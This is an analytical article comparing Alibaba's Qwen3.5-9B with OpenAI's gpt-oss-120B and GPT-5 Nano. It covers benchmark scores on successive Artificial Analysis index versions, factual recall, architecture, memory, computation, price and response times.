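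More reasoning didn't improve either model's Omniscience Index. At low effort, gpt-oss-120B got 15.7% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 78.1%. High effort gave it 348 more correct answers but also 342 more incorrect ones, so its index stayed at −50. GPT-5 Nano did slightly better at medium effort (−25) than at high (−28) because the extra reasoning added more wrong answers than right ones.

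The Omniscience Index can also give a misleadingly high score to a model that rarely answers. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original paper. Qwen3.5-0.8B scores about −35, far above the 9B, although it got only 1.1% of the questions right and gave no full answer to most of them. Reasoning loops may have left some of its replies unfinished, and a reply that stops before the answer would presumably count as not attempted.

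### Knowledge and model size

Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models answer more of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly:

| Qwen3.5 model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1.1% |
| 4B | 12.8% |
| 9B | 14.7% |
| 27B | 21.0% |
| 122B | 24.7% |
| 397B | 31.4% |

The 27B, which has three times as many parameters as the 9B, is about level with gpt-oss-120B. Artificial Analysis also compared the 27B with the full-size GPT-5. With GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, both scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, but on the Omniscience Index GPT-5 scored −10 and the 27B scored −42. The firm concluded that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters can't close that gap through reasoning effort alone.

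Factual recall depends on more than size. Qwen3 VL 8B got 20.1% of the questions right, well above the newer and slightly larger 9B. It also beat the larger Qwen3 VL 32B, which got 16.8%, so the 8B's score may be unusual. On the index as a whole, the 9B scored 15 points higher than Qwen3 VL 8B, but that improvement didn't come from better recall of facts.

### Harder tests and lower scores

Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the tests in its index since March, and the scores of older models have fallen sharply as a result. The models haven't changed, so scores are comparable only within one version:

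| Version of the index | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 Nano | Some newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (March 2026) | 32 | 33 | 27 | – |
| 4.3 | 14 | 12 | 13 (estimate) | GPT-5.6 Luna 38 |
| Current | – | 4 | – | GPT-6 Luna 28, Qwen4-35B-A3B 25, Qwen3.8-27B 20 |

On version 4.3, the 9B scores 14 (Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*), two points ahead of gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5 Nano's score is an estimate from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 nano (high) vs. GLM-4.5 (Reasoning)*. The order of the three models has changed, but all are now within two points of one another.

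A two-point lead means little when a model fails almost everything on several tests, because those tests can't measure how close it came and a small change on other tests can reverse the ranking. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, gpt-oss-120B scored 0% on a test of tasks in business software, 0% on the latest Terminal-Bench, 1% in research-level physics and 4% on questions about long professional documents. Most of its 12 points must come from the few tests where it did better, such as AA-LCR (52%) and SciCode (34%).

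Version 4.3.2, a slight revision, lowered the 9B's score again, to 11, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Qwen3.5 9B*. This doesn't show that the 9B ranks behind gpt-oss-120B, because gpt-oss-120B's score of 12 comes from the earlier version.

The current index is harder still. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1. They no longer include GPQA Diamond, IFBench or AA-LCR, the three tests that both Alibaba and Artificial Analysis had used to compare the 9B with gpt-oss-120B. Their replacements include FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks in real software projects and measures whether the person in charge of the project would accept the model's changes.

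Artificial Analysis gives gpt-oss-120B a score of 4 on this index, the median for open-weight models with 40 to 150 billion parameters. It lists no current score for Qwen3.5-9B or GPT-5 Nano. Their earlier results suggest that they would also score in the single digits, where differences would be even harder to interpret than on version 4.3.

### Newer small models

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 Nano more than once. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 nano* marks the model as deprecated and suggests GPT-5.4 nano instead. GPT-5.4 nano scored 40 at its highest effort on version 4.1.1 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis.

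GPT-5.6 Luna followed in July 2026. It scores 38 on version 4.3, more than three times gpt-oss-120B's score. It also does much better on factual recall, scoring −10 on the Omniscience Index compared with −49 for gpt-oss-120B. On a revised version of AA-LCR, it scores 84% compared with gpt-oss-120B's 52%.

Alibaba's small models have improved quickly too. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the 27-billion-parameter model had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest effort. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Luna's size, but Willison presumed it was much larger. Qwen3.8-27B's score has since dropped from 52 to 20, again because the index now uses harder tests.

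Alibaba released the latest of these models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026. Its language model has 35 billion parameters and uses about three billion for each token. Like the 9B, it accepts text, images and video, and TechNode reports that it has the same Apache 2.0 licence. Its context length is over a million tokens, about four times the 9B's.

At its highest reasoning effort, Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 on the current index. That is the best result for any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 智东西. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28. Among models that people can download and run themselves, Alibaba now leads OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B by 25 to 4. Those two models were released 16 months apart, so the gap is better evidence of how fast small models have improved than of which company makes better ones.

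Qwen4-35B-A3B isn't a direct successor to the 9B, because it has almost four times as many parameters. Alibaba doesn't appear to have released a newer model with about nine billion parameters. The later Qwen models that 智东西 names all have at least 27 billion, and the Artificial Analysis page for Qwen3.5-9B has no replacement notice, unlike the page for GPT-5 Nano. Two services still offer the 9B. In November, Alibaba said it would release small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another, so a new 9B may follow.

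## How can a 9-billion-parameter model compete with a much larger one, and at what cost?

Qwen3.5-9B has about a twelfth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120B, but it uses nearly twice as many on each token and writes about three times as much text on the same tests, so by a rough estimate its answers take six times as much computation. It needs less memory, however, which lets it run on a laptop. Alibaba credits reinforcement learning, joint training on text and images, and an efficient design for the Qwen3.5 family's results, but its model cards describe no experiment that separates their effects.

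### Total parameters, active parameters and memory

| | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 9.7B | 116.8B |
| Active parameters | 9.7B (about 8B for text alone) | 5.1B |
| Released files | 19.3 GB | about 65 GB |
| Storage per parameter | 16 bits | 4.25 bits for most |
| Compressed to 4 bits | about 6 GB | released that way |

gpt-oss-120B has 12 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B, using the 9.7 billion that Artificial Analysis lists for the smaller model. The usual figure of 13 times is based on exactly nine billion.

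gpt-oss-120B has few active parameters because nearly all of its parameters sit in "experts", small networks that work on some tokens and not others. According to OpenAI, each of the model's 36 layers has 128 experts, and a component called a router picks four of them for each token. The experts hold 114.7 billion parameters in total, so one token uses 4/128 of that, or 3.6 billion. Attention, the part that relates a token to earlier text, adds 1.0 billion. The table that turns the result into a choice of next token adds 0.6 billion, which brings the total to about 5.1 billion.

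The next token may need a different four experts, so the computer has to keep all 128 in memory. The active parameter count therefore estimates how much computation the model needs, not how much memory, as Raschka notes about an NVIDIA model of similar size in *Nemotron 3 Super Throughput Notes*.

Qwen3.5-9B has no experts to skip, but it still computes with slightly fewer than its 9.7 billion parameters when processing text. Text tokens don't pass through the part that processes images, and the model looks up entries in its input table instead of calculating with the whole table. OpenAI leaves the input table out of its active parameter counts. Applying the same rule to the dimensions in Qwen's configuration file gives about 8 billion active parameters for text, still well above gpt-oss-120B's 5.1 billion.

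As released, gpt-oss-120B takes up 3.4 times as much space as the 9B. (OpenAI gives its size as 60.8 GiB, and some reports copy the number as GB, a slightly smaller unit, without converting it.) The gap would be much wider if OpenAI hadn't compressed its model, which would need about 234 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the 9B takes up roughly 6 GB by Artificial Analysis's estimate, about one-eleventh the size of gpt-oss-120B. At that size the 9B fits on many laptops, while gpt-oss-120B is built to fit on a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

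The compressed 9B may not match the scores in Alibaba's tables. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B with the compression in place, so its published scores already include any loss of quality. Alibaba released the small Qwen3.5 models at 16 bits and had not published its own 4-bit versions when Artificial Analysis reviewed them. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured only a half-point difference on its index between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but that model is far larger than the 9B, and NVIDIA compressed it itself.

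### A dense model with two kinds of attention

Like VentureBeat, *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* calls the small models mixture-of-experts models. Its subheading applies the term to sizes "from less than 1B parameters", although the article says the family also includes dense models.

Qwen's configuration file for the 9B lists 32 layers and no experts or router. Each layer has one ordinary feed-forward network, a block of calculations that processes every token the same way. The 9B's name also lacks the ending that Alibaba uses to show the active parameters of its mixture-of-experts models, as in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters.

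The 9B model is unusual in how it keeps track of earlier text. Its layers come in eight groups of four. In each group, three layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses ordinary attention.

An ordinary attention layer stores two sets of numbers for every token so far, a key that works like a label and a value that holds the content. The layer compares each new token with all the stored keys and combines the values of the best matches. This allows exact recall, but the store and the number of comparisons both grow with every token.

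A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a summary of fixed size instead. For each new token, it:

1. fades the old summary by an amount that depends on the token (the "gate")
2. looks up what the summary already holds under the token's key
3. writes in the difference between that and the new value (the "delta")
4. reads out whatever is relevant to the current token.

Suppose a long document puts a meeting in room 4 and, fifty pages later, moves it to room 7. In simplified terms, a Gated DeltaNet layer can replace 4 with 7 under the same key. That is efficient for finding the current room, but the layer may no longer hold the original one. An ordinary attention layer still has both entries. Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models* explains that the two kinds of layer are mixed because models that rely only on a fixed-size summary lose fine detail and get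 worse at finding one fact among thousands of tokens.

The configuration file shows how much memory this saves. Each Gated DeltaNet layer's summary holds about 524,000 numbers, however long the text is. An ordinary attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, so it holds more than the summary after 256 tokens. At the 9B's full context length of 262,144 tokens, the eight attention layers need about 8.6 GB to store these numbers. If all 32 layers used ordinary attention, they would need about 34 GB, more than the model itself.

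gpt-oss-120B saves memory in a different way. Half of its layers look back over only the last 128 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the most it can take, its stores need about 4.8 GB, compared with 4.3 GB for the 9B at the same length. The 9B's layout therefore makes long documents practical on a small computer, but it has only a slight advantage over gpt-oss-120B's.

### How much the models write

With thinking on, Qwen3.5-9B generated about 260 million output tokens to complete the Intelligence Index in March 2026. Qwen3.5-27B generated 98 million, and Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter model generated 86 million. All four small Qwen3.5 models generated more than 200 million, well above the totals for the Qwen3 models they replaced.

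The token count for gpt-oss-120B has to be estimated from another model's. Six days after publishing the 9B's count, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had used 110 million tokens, around 40% more than gpt-oss-120B at high effort. That puts gpt-oss-120B at about 79 million tokens (110 million divided by 1.4). The dates suggest that the 9B and Nemotron counts come from the same version of the index. If so, the 9B wrote about 3.3 times as much as gpt-oss-120B.

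A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For the 9B, with 9.7 billion active parameters and 260 million tokens, that makes 2 × 9.7 billion × 260 million, or about 5.0 billion billion operations.

| Model | Active parameters | Output tokens | Operations (billion billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 5.1B | about 79 million | 0.8 |
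| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17B | 86 million | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 9.7B | 260 million | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 98 million | 5.3 |

The 9B needed about six times as much computation as gpt-oss-120B to get nearly the same index score. Counting 8 billion active parameters for the 9B instead of 9.7 billion lowers the estimate to five times. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the computation for reading the questions and for comparing each token with earlier ones.

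The 9B also used a lot of computation for its score compared with Alibaba's larger models. Qwen3.5-27B wrote so much less that it used about the same amount of computation as the 9B, and it scored ten points higher on the index. The 397-billion-parameter model used less computation than either. Someone with enough memory for the 27B therefore has little reason to choose the 9B for hard questions, at least if both models write as much as they did in these tests.

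### Waiting time and price

| | Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | gpt-oss-120B, high effort | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $0.14 | $0.15 | $0.05 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Wait before the answer starts | 41 seconds | 10 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Output tokens per second | 58 | 224 | 119 |

The prices and waiting times for the two open-weight models are medians across hosting services in November 2026, from Artificial Analysis's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* and its page for gpt-oss-120B. Their speeds are one or two months older. GPT-5 Nano's price is the one OpenAI set at launch, which LLM Stats, a model comparison site, still listed in April 2026. Its speed and waiting time come from Price Per Token, another comparison site, which doesn't give the reasoning effort. A two-minute wait would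 be surprising at minimal effort, so that figure is a poor guide to how GPT-5 Nano performs in ordinary use.

The 9B has the lowest output price of the three, but its extra output cancels the saving over gpt-oss-120B. At these prices, the 9B's 260 million output tokens would cost $52, compared with $47 for gpt-oss-120B's 79 million. GPT-5 Nano would have to write 130 million tokens to cost as much as the 9B. GPT-5 Nano's computation can't be estimated because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. Its price can't replace that estimate because it also reflects OpenAI's commercial decisions.

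On a later, harder version of the index, the 9B cost more than gpt-oss-120B. Artificial Analysis put its average cost at $0.21 per task, while Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* gives $0.11 for gpt-oss-120B. The two figures come from slightly different editions, 4.3.2 and 4.3, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The 9B has a longer wait in the table mostly because its hosts produce fewer tokens per second. gpt-oss-120B's first token arrives after 0.75 seconds, and its answer starts about nine seconds later. At 224 tokens per second, it could produce about 2,000 tokens of reasoning in those nine seconds. The same calculation gives about 2,300 for the 9B, so the two models seem to reason at similar length on the prompts used to measure these waits.

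On hard problems, the 9B takes longer because it writes more tokens and generates each one more slowly. If gpt-oss-120B writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and the 9B writes 10,000, which is close to the ratio on the index, the wait is about 13 seconds for gpt-oss-120B and nearly three minutes for the 9B.

Part of the difference in speed comes from the hosts. Fifteen services offer gpt-oss-120B, and only two offer Qwen3.5-9B. Artificial Analysis measured the 9B at 98 tokens per second with thinking off and 58 with it on, although the model does the same computation for each token in both settings. It listed one host with thinking off and two with it on, so the additional host was probably slower.

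Turning thinking off cuts Qwen3.5-9B's wait to 2.0 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis, while gpt-oss-120B takes 1.8 seconds at low reasoning effort. But the benchmark scores in Alibaba's main tables are for thinking mode.

People who run the 9B on their own computer pay for hardware and electricity instead of paying per token, and their documents can stay on the machine. The model's long reasoning still takes time, and a laptop may well be slower than the companies that host the model.

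### Where the high scores might come from

The 9B's extra computation per token doesn't by itself explain how Alibaba got such good answers from the model. Several other factors could explain it, and Alibaba changed most of them at the same time.

**Longer reasoning** is the easiest explanation to test, because users can switch thinking off. Without it, the 4B scored about six points lower on GPQA Diamond but still matched gpt-oss-20B at high effort. The 4B may still work through some steps in its visible answer, which would make the true effect of reasoning larger. Contest maths probably depends more on long reasoning, but the gpt-oss models benefit from it there too, so the advantage isn't unique to Qwen.

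**Reinforcement learning** is one of the explanations Qwen gives in its model cards, which describe training "across million-agent environments" with increasingly complex tasks. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning on the gpt-oss models, so any advantage from it would have to come from the amount or kind of training.

An older model in Alibaba's text table, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, provides a partial check. It has eight times as many parameters as the 9B but uses only about three billion per token, and DeepLearning.AI reports that Qwen3.5 builds on its architecture. The 9B scores higher on 16 of the 26 tests. Its widest lead is 21.7 points, on the customer service tasks in TAU2-Bench. It also leads by 17.6 points on DeepPlanning and 16.4 on BFCL-V4, which tests how well a model chooses software functions. Qwen3-Next scores higher on four of the five knowledge and science tests, but by at most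 2.6 points.

One would expect this pattern if the newer model's training had concentrated on agent tasks and the older model had more room to store facts. The pattern also suggests that architecture isn't the main cause of the gains, since the older model already had much of the same design. But the two models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* even suggests that Alibaba may have given its smallest models too little reinforcement learning.

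**Newer and broader training data** is another plausible explanation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B on text alone, with a knowledge cutoff almost two years before the 9B's release. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on text and images together, which it calls early fusion, and used far more image-and-text material than for Qwen3. This could account for much of the 9B's strength on documents and charts, but it is less clear why it would help with text-only science questions. Newer data may also include leaked test questions. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120B took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 processors. Alibaba gives no comparable figure in the 9B's model card, so readers can't tell whether it used more computing per parameter.

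**Distillation** means training a small model on a stronger one's outputs. Alibaba had a suitable model to distill from, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which it released two weeks before the 9B. The model cards don't list distillation among the improvements, but Alibaba may still have used it. If it did, the 9B's outputs didn't become as short as the larger model's, since it writes three times as much.

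Comparing generations doesn't separate these causes either. On the Intelligence Index, the new 9B gained 15 points over the closest older Qwen model in size, the 4B gained 9, the 2B 3 and the 0.8B 2.5. The larger of these models benefited most, but Alibaba changed the architecture, the data and the training together. To measure each effect, Alibaba would have to train versions of the 9B that each leave out one change, then run the same tests on them. Outside researchers can't do this with the released model because they don't have the training data.
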